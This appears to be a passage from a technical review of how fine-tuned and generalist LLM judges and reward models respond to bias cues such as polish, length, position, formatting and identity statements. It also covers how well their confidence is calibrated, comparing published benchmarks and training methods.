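Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned generative judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) on LLMBar. The benchmark has one set of ordinary answer pairs and four adversarial sets, in which one answer in each pair is polished but wrong. On the adversarial sets, the fine-tuned judges picked the correct answer in 16.5% to 46.8% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set, while GPT-4 did so in 64.2% to 76.6%. On the ordinary pairs, the fine-tuned judges scored 53% to 70% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

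A judge guessing at random would score about 50%. Scores near 20% suggest that polish led the judges to prefer the wrong answer, which is a bias as well as a lack of ability. Human labels did not prevent this, since Auto-J, the only one of the four judges with human labels, scored 20.9% to 46.8% on the adversarial sets, about the same as the judges that had learned from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from language modelling, since a model trained to write fluent text may also favour it when judging. In support, they trained a classifier from DeBERTa, a smaller model that reads text but does not write it, and it beat all four judges on every adversarial set. But DeBERTa still scored below 50% on three of the four sets, and GPT-4, which did best, is a language model, so language modelling can't be the whole explanation. Training the judges to evaluate text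 probably taught them some of the preference for polish.

The fine-tuned judges were also less flexible. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept their usual output format and wrote no reasoning first. Auto-J and Prometheus performed about the same whether or not the prompt told them to judge a specific quality, such as factual accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned general models into classifiers for one task. A developer who finds a bias in such a judge may therefore be unable to reduce it with a better prompt.

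The evidence in favour of fine-tuning comes from Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*. They trained FLAMe, a generative judge built on Google's PaLM 2 with 24 billion parameters, on 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks, and excluded labels written by models such as GPT-4. They then measured its biases on CoBBLEr, a benchmark of six biases on which lower scores are better:

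| Bias tested | GPT-4 | FLAMe |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Real model names shown instead of aliases | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Length | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Preference for its own answers | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| A claim that most people prefer one answer | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| An irrelevant remark about one answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Nearly all of FLAMe's advantage comes from the rows for model names and for a judge's own answers. Without them, both evaluators average 0.07. The score for own answers is hard to interpret because Vu and colleagues say that FLAMe, unlike the generalist judges, does not grade its own responses. FLAMe was clearly worse than GPT-4 when the prompt claimed majority support for one answer, although Vu and colleagues report that it was better than GPT-4 or level with it on all six biases.

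The average is a rough guide. The six measures have different baselines, so choosing at random scores 0.30, almost the same as GPT-4. Vu and colleagues also took GPT-4's scores from the 2023 paper that introduced CoBBLEr but converted the questions into their own format for FLAMe, so the two judges received different prompts.

The most useful comparison would be with PaLM 2 before the additional training, but Vu and colleagues made it only for accuracy, which rose from 62.9% to 86.0% on RewardBench. Their bias results leave out the original model. FLAMe therefore shows that an evaluator trained on a large and varied set of human judgments can have low bias scores for order and length, but not how much of that came from the training.

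The two studies are compatible because LLMBar tests whether evaluators prefer a polished answer to a correct one, while most of CoBBLEr tests whether answer order, names and remarks in the prompt sway them. FLAMe also had a larger base model and far more human labels than the judges in Huang and colleagues' study. A direct comparison would need to run generalist and fine-tuned evaluators on the same test.

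### Twelve cues and eighteen evaluators

Zhou and colleagues built a test, JudgeBiasBench, from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of answer pairs with human preference labels. For each of twelve cues, they sampled 500 pairs and added the cue in a way that favoured the worse answer.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers for seven cues: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, positive emotion and concrete detail. It added the cue to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. For gender and race, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. For the other three cues, they left the answers unchanged. They told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer, showed the better answer second instead of first, or inserted a phrase between the answers ("wait, wait,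 wait… let me think about it") that made the second look like a correction of the first.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a generalist judge, was right on 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs. After the cues were added, it got 384 of those 3,777 wrong, a bias sensitivity rate of 10.2%. The rate covers only pairs the judge first got right, so its existing mistakes are not counted as bias.

The test covered seven generalist judges, four fine-tuned generative judges and seven reward models. Reward models score each answer separately, so the three cues that depend on order or on remarks in the judging prompt don't apply to them. Their overall rates therefore cover nine cues, while those for generalist judges cover twelve. The last column of this table compares all 18 evaluators on the same nine cues. It averages each evaluator's published rates for those cues, weighted by the number of pairs, as Zhou and colleagues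 do for their overall figures.

| Evaluator | Accuracy before cues | Sensitivity, twelve cues | Sensitivity, nine shared cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generalist judges** | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% | 26.9% | 24.6% |
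| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 34.5% |
| **Fine-tuned generative judges** | | | |
| Selene 1 Mini (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% | 23.9% | 27.6% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 53.4% | 31.6% | 33.7% |
| Auto-J 13B | 65.6% | 38.5% | 46.7% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.8% |
| **Reward models** | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 80.3% | n/a | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 83.0% | n/a | 11.4% |
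| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 79.8% | n/a | 20.6% |
| GRM (Llama 3 8B) | 79.8% | n/a | 23.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 83.1% | n/a | 23.3% |
| RewardBench 2 (Llama 3.1 8B Tulu 3) | 80.3% | n/a | 25.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (Llama 3.1 8B Base) | 79.3% | n/a | 26.6% |

On the nine shared cues, the generalist judges average 17.7%, the reward models 20.2% and the fine-tuned generative judges 40.0%. The fine-tuned generative judges look better across all twelve cues, where they average 34.1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose judges are more robust and that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features. The averages for the four fine-tuned generative judges are consistent with that conclusion, but the gap between generalist judges and reward models is small and depends on which cues are included.

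On average, reward models were less sensitive than generalist judges to length (24.6% against 31.5%), citations (7.7% against 12.4%) and agreement with the user (16.2% against 19.7%). They were more sensitive to formatting (36.2% against 24.5%), gender (25.9% against 15.9%) and race (31.5% against 21.3%). With gender and race excluded, the two groups' overall averages are almost equal, at 18.0% for reward models and 17.4% for generalist judges.

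Zhou and colleagues interpret the results for gender and race as evidence of discriminatory associations in reward models. That is possible, but the test has no neutral statement for comparison. "I am a woman" is irrelevant to most questions, and it is false when a chatbot writes it, so an evaluator could mark the answer down for either reason. Adding "I am a morning person" to the same answers would show how much of the penalty applies to any irrelevant personal remark. Still, reward models differ widely. The race statement reversed 55.0% of the correct verdicts of the model built on Tulu 3, compared with 18.0% for one of the Skywork models.

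### What the sensitivity rate leaves out

Random changes in verdicts can produce a high sensitivity rate even when a cue doesn't pull them in one direction. An evaluator that chose at random would have a rate of 50% with no bias, because half of its correct verdicts would change by chance. JudgeLM was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, so some of its 31.6% sensitivity rate is probably noise.

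The cues had a strong directional effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes were more balanced, with 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, and was the only evaluator for which the difference was not statistically significant.

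Oddly, a cue favouring the worse answer often corrected a mistake, perhaps partly because of how Zhou and colleagues selected the pairs. After adding a cue, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generalist judge, compare the edited answers and kept only the pairs on which it agreed with the original human label. For the length cue, 291 of the 500 pairs remained. This step removes pairs in which the edit really made the worse answer better, but also pairs in which the cue misled Gemini. Because Gemini judged the remaining pairs correctly, they are probably easier for other strong generalist judges too.

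A small human check suggests that the remaining pairs are mostly sound. Two doctoral students examined 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the original order of quality still held in 97. They were instructed never to count the added feature as a reason to prefer an answer. The benchmark therefore measures how far an evaluator's choices depart from quality rather than from annotators' preferences. A fine-tuned evaluator that accurately learned its annotators' taste for headings and bold type would do badly on the formatting cue, even if it matched its labels perfectly.

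The rate also counts only complete reversals. Because reward models give scores, Zhou and colleagues could also measure the gap between the scores of the better and worse answers, which shrank for all seven models. For the RewardBench 2 model built on the base version of Llama, the average gap fell from 2.64 to 1.44, while for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 it fell only from 9.15 to 8.54. When the gap is large, a cue can influence the scores without changing which answer wins.

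### Age, size and source of labels

The fine-tuned and generalist judges in JudgeBiasBench also differ in age and size. JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus build on open models from the early years of chatbots, while several of the generalist judges are much larger and more recent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest generalist judge, had higher sensitivity on the nine shared cues than JudgeLM or Selene, which suggests that a model's age and ability account for part of the gap.

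All seven reward models have about 8 billion parameters. Only two of the generalist judges are of similar size, Qwen3 8B (20.8% sensitivity) and Qwen2.5 7B (24.6%). Five of the reward models were less sensitive than Qwen2.5 7B, a sixth was about half a point more sensitive, and the average for all seven was slightly below Qwen3 8B. Among small models, then, prompted generalist judges had no general advantage over reward models in these results.

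Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning for the robustness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi K2, which they do not list as a reasoning model, was less sensitive to the nine shared cues than DeepSeek R1 or o4-mini. Overall ability could explain the pattern about as well as reasoning.

The source of the labels also differs, since JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's verdicts rather than human judgments. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning requires comparing evaluators that share a starting model but differ in training.

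### The same model before and after fine-tuning

Qwen3 8B appears in JudgeBiasBench both as a generalist judge and as the starting point for a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The comparison holds the model family and size constant:

| Cue | Prompted Qwen3 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 41.2% | 12.5% |
| Agreement with the user | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Race | 29.5% | 18.0% |
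| Confident wording | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Citations of authority | 12.9% | 3.5% |
| Concrete detail | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| Positive emotion | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Gender | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.4% | 22.2% |

Sensitivity fell for eight of the nine cues and hardly changed for formatting. Across all nine, it fell from 20.8% to 11.4%, while accuracy on the original pairs rose from 73.7% to 80.3%. Preference training coincided with large reductions in several biases that people often blame on it, including preferences for length and agreement.

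The result for formatting may reflect labels that favour headings and lists, as in some of the preference data described earlier. The result for length could differ if the training data included enough long answers that lost. Both explanations are guesses, because the comparison does not include an analysis of the training labels.

The evaluators differ in output format as well as training. The prompted judge writes a verdict on both answers, while the reward model scores each one separately. When Zhou and colleagues moved the better answer from first place to second, the prompted judge changed 45.8% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. The reward model's design, rather than its training, prevents this mistake. Scoring answers separately might also weaken the effect of other cues, such as one answer being longer. The labels used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 were also not purely human, since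 its developers describe their method as "human-AI synergy".

Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this comparison. As a baseline for a training method that targets known biases, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 65,000 ordinary preference pairs, once as a reward model and once as a generative judge. The reward model's accuracy on the original pairs rose from 68.2% to 77.0%, but it also became easier to mislead with the nine shared cues, as its sensitivity to them rose from 24.6% to 33.3%. In a second run with a different loss function, sensitivity was 30.4%.

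The same model became less sensitive when trained as a generative judge, with its rate on all twelve cues falling from 26.9% to 20.7%. Zhou and colleagues first trained it on reasoning written by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the preference labels. The published results do not break down the 20.7% by cue, but even if the other three cues had never changed a verdict, its rate on the nine shared cues would be at most 31.0%, still below the first reward model's 33.3%. The generative judge differed in its objective, its use of written reasoning and its help from GPT-4o, and any of these could explain the improvement.

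The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B is less clear. The prompted model had a sensitivity of 31.6% on the twelve cues, compared with 23.9% for Selene, a fine-tuned generative judge built on the same model. But the cues lowered the accuracy of both by about 14 points, from 71.2% to 56.9% for the prompted model and from 75.2% to 60.8% for Selene. The prompted model changed more verdicts both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Fine-tuning seems to have made the judge more accurate and more stable without reducing the net loss of accuracy from the cues.

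### The same starting model with different data

Five of the reward models in JudgeBiasBench build on Llama 3.1 8B, and their sensitivity rates range from 11.4% to 26.6%. Accuracy does not explain this range. The RewardBench 2 model built on the Instruct version was right on 83.1% of the original pairs and had a sensitivity rate of 23.3%, while the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on 83.0% and had a rate of 11.4%.

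Zhou and colleagues attribute the better result to larger and better-filtered preference data. The two Skywork generations built on Llama 3.1 8B support this explanation, since sensitivity fell from 20.6% for the older one to 11.4% for the newer one. The largest improvement was for formatting, from 46.8% to 20.4%. However, the developers may also have changed the training method between generations.

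The older Skywork data also contained the imbalance towards structured answers that an earlier audit found. Of the seven reward models in JudgeBiasBench, the two trained on this data, Skywork-Reward v0.2 and GRM, were the most sensitive to formatting, at 46.8% and 50.2%. The three RewardBench 2 models ranged from 35.2% to 40.4%. We would expect this pattern if the imbalance in the labels had strengthened the preference for structured answers, but the models also differ in other ways.

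The starting point also matters. The three RewardBench 2 models began from different stages of Llama's training. Their overall rates were within 3.3 points of one another, but their rates for single cues differed much more. Concrete detail misled the model built on the base version in 38.2% of cases and the one built on Tulu 3 in 14.8%. For race, the order reversed, with 43.1% for the base version and 55.0% for Tulu 3. Some of these differences could be inherited from the starting models, as with the preferences for particular words that survive reward-model training, but the developers may also have used different data or settings.

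### Training the rationale as well as the verdict

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DECERT, a method that trains generative judges on the quality of written rationales as well as on human choices. The researchers began with about 12,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote three judgments and Qwen3 8B wrote five, each with a rationale and a verdict.

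Other models then scored each rationale on three points: whether its claims were true, whether it covered the important differences between the answers, and whether its reasons supported the verdict. DECERT combines these into one quality score, Q, between 0 and 1, and ranks the judgments by:

total = (O + 0.5 × Q) / 1.5

O is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with a poor rationale (Q = 0.2) scores 0.73, while a wrong verdict with an excellent rationale (Q = 0.9) scores 0.30. A correct verdict therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, and the rationale only affects the ranking of judgments with the same verdict.

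In one example, the question was how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres, which is about 6.62 hours. One answer gave that figure, and the other gave about five minutes after a unit conversion mistake. Two of the sampled judgments chose the correct answer. One identified the mistake, and its rationale scored 0.98. The other called the five-minute figure factually correct and preferred the correct answer mainly for its presentation, and its rationale scored 0.49. Ordinary training on verdicts would treat both judgments as equally good.

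Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B first to imitate the highest-scoring judgments, then to favour higher-scoring judgments over lower-scoring ones using direct preference optimization. They swapped the order of the answers in new HelpSteer3 pairs and measured how often each judge still picked the same answer.

| Judge | Accuracy in original order | Same answer after swap | Correct in both orders |
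|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 63.9% | 61.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama, imitation only | 70.1% | 67.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama, both stages | 73.0% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 65.2% | 67.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3, imitation only | 68.5% | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3, both stages | 71.5% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

After both stages, agreement rose by 13.0 points for Llama and 13.5 points for Qwen. Both models still read the two answers together before writing their verdicts, so the improvement does not come from scoring each answer separately. Sun and colleagues also did not train the models on swapped copies of the same pair or reward consistency directly.

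Imitation alone raised agreement by 6.4 points for Llama but only 0.6 for Qwen. Qwen had written five of every eight sampled judgments, so imitating the best of them may have taught it little. The quality of the rationale also influenced which judgments the models imitated, so even this first stage differed from ordinary training on human labels.

Higher agreement between the two orders does not always mean better judgment. Position affected fewer of Qwen's verdicts after training, but some of the newly stable verdicts were mistakes. The share of pairs on which it chose the correct answer in both orders rose by 9.3 points, while the share on which it chose the wrong answer in both orders rose from 14.3% to 18.5%. Sun and colleagues ran Qwen with some randomness in its output, so part of its original inconsistency was probably noise, which training can reduce by making the model more certain.

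These results do not show how much of the improvement came from the human labels, which would require comparing DECERT with a version that learns only from the verdicts. Sun and colleagues tested such a version on JudgeBench, where the full method raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 42.6% for Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% for Qwen. They do not report the verdict-only version's agreement after swapping on HelpSteer3. The DECERT results show that fine-tuning can reduce position bias considerably, but training on human choices alone may reduce it less.

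### When the answers change

A fine-tuned evaluator learns from answers written by particular models, and developers may later use it on answers from newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this change in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Their main experiment used competition mathematics problems with known solutions. They divided the models that wrote the answers into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%.

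Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. A judge therefore couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the better model. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models with three training methods, which gave nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers, and measured:

change = accuracy on stronger models' answers − accuracy on weaker models' answers

Accuracy, which here means choosing the correct answer in both orders, fell for all nine judges, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training new judges on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

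The loss seems to come mostly from the mismatch between the answers a judge was trained on and the answers it grades. If the main cause were that the stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect, judges trained on the stronger models' answers should do better on the weaker models' answers. In the reverse test, eight of the nine did worse on them, by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

Fine-tuned judges also did worse on new questions. Singh and colleagues tested them on fresh answers to questions from the training set and on answers to questions they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. Some of what fine-tuning teaches is evidently specific to the training questions.

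Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers recovered part of the loss. The drop between weaker and stronger models' answers shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the largest judge, which has 24 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues tested this with only one of the three training methods.

None of these experiments used human preferences. The first version of *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covered only mathematics, and the 2026 version added multiple-choice questions from other subjects, again with known answers. The labels recorded which answer was correct, so judges could not learn a human preference for length or formatting from them. The lower accuracy also does not by itself show bias, since the judges may only have failed to recognise unfamiliar mistakes. The main comparisons were between fine-tuned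 judges, so they don't show whether a generalist judge would have kept its accuracy.

The results still suggest another reason for the poor scores of the older fine-tuned judges in JudgeBiasBench. According to Huang and colleagues, JudgeLM was trained on answers by models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and PandaLM on answers by models such as LLaMA and Bloom, all from the early period of open chatbots. Those answers may have included few that were fluent and well organised but wrong. Polish would then have been a fairly reliable sign of quality in the training data, but a misleading one once weaker answers were polished too. Retraining the same judges on recent answers, with the same source of labels, would show how much of their sensitivity comes from the age of the data.

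## Whether an evaluator's confidence matches its accuracy

Many evaluators report which answer is better and how confident they are. A developer can use that confidence to accept confident verdicts automatically and send doubtful ones to a person, or to give doubtful verdicts less weight in training. Both uses go wrong if verdicts with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Fine-tuning can change an evaluator's confidence a lot even when it changes few verdicts, so accuracy and bias tests may miss this effect.

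### Measuring calibration

An evaluator is calibrated if 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each one:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

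Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose an evaluator gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 70%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. Accuracy in the second group is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

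Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

A right verdict at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The evaluator in the example has a Brier score of 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% confidence every time. If it stated 70% instead of 90% for the first group, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would fall to 0.222.

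A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. The evaluator was right on 66 of the 100 verdicts, so it could also reach an ECE of zero by stating 66% every time. A developer could not then use its confidence to tell the safer verdicts from the riskier ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but bases its comparisons on the Brier score and a related measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. ECE also depends on the width of the bins, so *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure without bins as its main one and reports ECE beside it.

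A calibration curve for preference data is meaningless if researchers record only the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, because every prediction above 0.5 is then right by definition. Shen and colleagues and *RewardUQ* (2026) avoid this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

### Honest odds on a biased choice

An evaluator can be perfectly calibrated to annotators who are themselves biased. The simple reward model described earlier learned to give the longer of two equally good answers a 60% chance of being chosen, because annotators chose it 60% of the time. Its ECE against their choices is zero, but a prediction based only on quality would have been 50%.

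*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) states the condition for calibration formally:

E[Y | q(Z)] = q(Z)

Here q(Z) is the judge's probability that the first answer in comparison Z is better, and Y is 1 if a person from the target population prefers that answer and 0 otherwise. The condition compares the judge's probabilities with people's preferences, not with the quality of the answers. The average covers a particular set of comparisons, so a judge that meets the condition on one set may fail it on another.

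Good calibration can hide an evaluator's deviation from the annotators' preferences. For example, an evaluator might give 200 verdicts, all at 70% confidence, and be right on 80 of the 100 pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer and 60 of the 100 in which they chose the shorter one. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero, but it picked the longer answer 120 times and the annotators did so 100 times. An evaluator can also be overconfident without leaning towards longer answers, for instance if it reports 95% confidence in verdicts that are right 70% of the time.

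### Where the confidence comes from

A reward model's confidence comes from the difference between two scores, so it applies to a comparison and not to a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore calls for converting the scores in an extra step when a use needs a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor put individual scores from the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 through the logistic function and read each result as the probability that the answer was correct. The predicted rate of correct answers was 90%, while the true rate was 47%.

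Generative judges offer several sources of confidence. The simplest is to ask the judge for a percentage. Another is to run the judge ten times with some randomness and count the votes, so that eight verdicts for A give 80%. Developers with access to the model's raw scores for the next token can also compare those for the letters A and B:

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B)) = σ(l_A − l_B)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but no one has trained a generalist judge to make l_A − l_B match how often people prefer A.

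A judge can repeat the same mistake, so consistent scores across runs don't show that it is accurate. Tiwari's small models gave nearly identical scores each time but agreed poorly with people. Token probabilities are a poor guide to confidence when the judge writes a rationale before its verdict. The rationale has probably settled the verdict by the time the judge reaches the letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 1 however doubtful the reasoning was. A judge can also state its confidence as a percentage, but nothing in ordinary training ties that number to how often the judge is right.

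### What split votes teach

Ten people compare two answers, and seven choose A. If the developer stores only the majority label for this pair and all similar ones, training keeps widening A's lead in score and pushes the evaluator's confidence towards 100%. If the developer keeps the split, or enters the ten votes as separate labels, training settles at a confidence of 70%. Both evaluators rank A higher, so a test of accuracy against the majority would find no difference between them, even though only the second evaluator's confidence reflects how much people disagreed.

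*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the split between annotators as the training target instead of treating disagreement as noise around a single true ranking. Data with several annotations for each comparison is scarce, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such preference datasets.

Labels can also record how much better one answer is than another. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models that learn from such labels are better calibrated, are less confident when the preference is slight, and far less often score the worse answer much higher. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded levels of quality and compares them with a Qwen 2.5 32B baseline on RewardBench. The expected calibration error was 26.7% for the baseline and 10.6% and 5.2% for two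 trained versions. Their accuracy was also higher, at 81.0% and 90.9% against 69.6%, so part of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy at the same level of confidence.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, applied the idea to generative judges. They trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B to write the probability that a random member of a population would prefer answer B. One version imitated vote shares from ten votes per pair. Another used reinforcement learning on single votes, with this reward:

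reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of voters prefer B, stating 70% scores 0.79 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.70. The judge therefore scores highest by reporting the true split, even though it receives at most one vote on each pair.

The table compares this second version with two ways of using the original model. The first asks the model for a percentage. The second, temperature scaling, divides the scores for the letters A and B by a single number, fitted on labelled examples, to make the probabilities more or less extreme.

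| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stated percentage | 0.118 | 0.162 | 73.0% |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 79.6% |
| Gemma, trained on single votes | 0.088 | 0.095 | 89.3% |
| Qwen, stated percentage | 0.185 | 0.228 | 49.6% |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.165 | 64.9% |
| Qwen, trained on single votes | 0.102 | 0.110 | 90.1% |

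Fine-tuning improved calibration and reduced position bias in both models. But for Gemma, fitting a single parameter gave a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than full training did. The trained judge had a better Brier score largely because its verdicts agreed with the majority more often, 87.1% of the time compared with 77.7% before training.

Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, cast the votes in this experiment under randomly assigned personas, so the judges' confidence was calibrated to agreement with Gemini. On a separate test with three human labels per pair, the trained Gemma judge matched the human majority 73.2% of the time, versus 66.5% for GPT-4. The researchers did not measure the Gemma judge's calibration on those human labels.

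Random mistakes in labels can lower calibration error too. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the reward model's expected calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original reward model was overconfident, and the flips pulled its predictions towards 0.5, which brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. They did not help the model identify which of its verdicts were more likely to be wrong, and in a well-calibrated model the same flips would cause underconfidence.

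### Overconfidence before any training to judge

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 generalist judges on JudgeBench, in which one answer in each pair is correct and the other subtly wrong. When the judges stated their confidence as a percentage, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11.8% for Qwen3 235B to 74.2% for Mistral Nemo, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 18.0% and GPT-4.1 at 26.4%. The judges tended to give confidence of 90% or more to verdicts that were right much less often. GPT-4o's ECE was 39.3% with stated percentages, and it was higher when confidence came from token probabilities (45.1%) or ten repeated runs (47.1%).

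These figures probably overstate the overconfidence. Tian and colleagues report an accuracy of 42.0% and an ECE of 47.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, while Radharapu and colleagues found 64.4% and 14.5% for the same model on a larger set of JudgeBench pairs. JudgeBench's official protocol shows each pair in both orders, and a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes can lose credit for the pair while its stated confidence stays high. Accuracies below 50% on a choice between two answers would fit such a rule, in which case part of the measured overconfidence would be position bias.

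Nobody had fine-tuned these models for judging, so their overconfidence must have an earlier source. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) looked for that source by comparing six pretrained models with the assistants made from them. They measured each model's confidence on MMLU questions from the probabilities it gave the four answer letters. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the pretrained models and 0.193 for the assistants given the same plain prompt. It rose to 0.220 when the questions were put in the assistants' usual chat format. Average accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points at the first step and 1.1 at the second. Most of the increase in ECE therefore came from turning the models into assistants, and a small part came from the chat format.

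The chat format can affect a model's confidence in an answer by marking who gave it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. A judge that rates its own verdict right after writing it is in much the same position, although the experiment used exam questions rather than comparisons of answers.

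Developers usually train an assistant both to imitate example answers and to score well on preferences or rewards, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) does, by training the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in different ways. Imitation produced calibrated confidence across seven tasks, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization produced overconfidence. The difference comes from the training objectives, since imitation raises the probability of each answer in proportion to how often it occurs in the data, whereas reward training keeps shifting probability towards whatever scores best.

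Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe the result for preference data as preference collapse:

π(chosen | x) / [π(chosen | x) + π(rejected | x)] > P(people prefer chosen)

If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, a model fine-tuned on their preferences may give that answer a hypothetical 95% of the probability shared between the two. This overconfidence arguably carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

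Training without human preferences can also worsen calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics, using a program to check final answers and rewarding correct ones. The model's average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration on competition problems got worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises a related incentive in ordinary benchmarks, which give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting doubt.

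The evidence therefore points to reward-driven training as the main cause of poor calibration, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that also attributes it to imitating example answers and training on synthetic data. A generalist judge acquires the problem when it is trained as an assistant. A reward model may start from an overconfident assistant's weights, but its Bradley-Terry loss rewards probabilities that match how often people prefer each answer, provided the labels preserve their disagreements.

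### The same judges before and after fine-tuning

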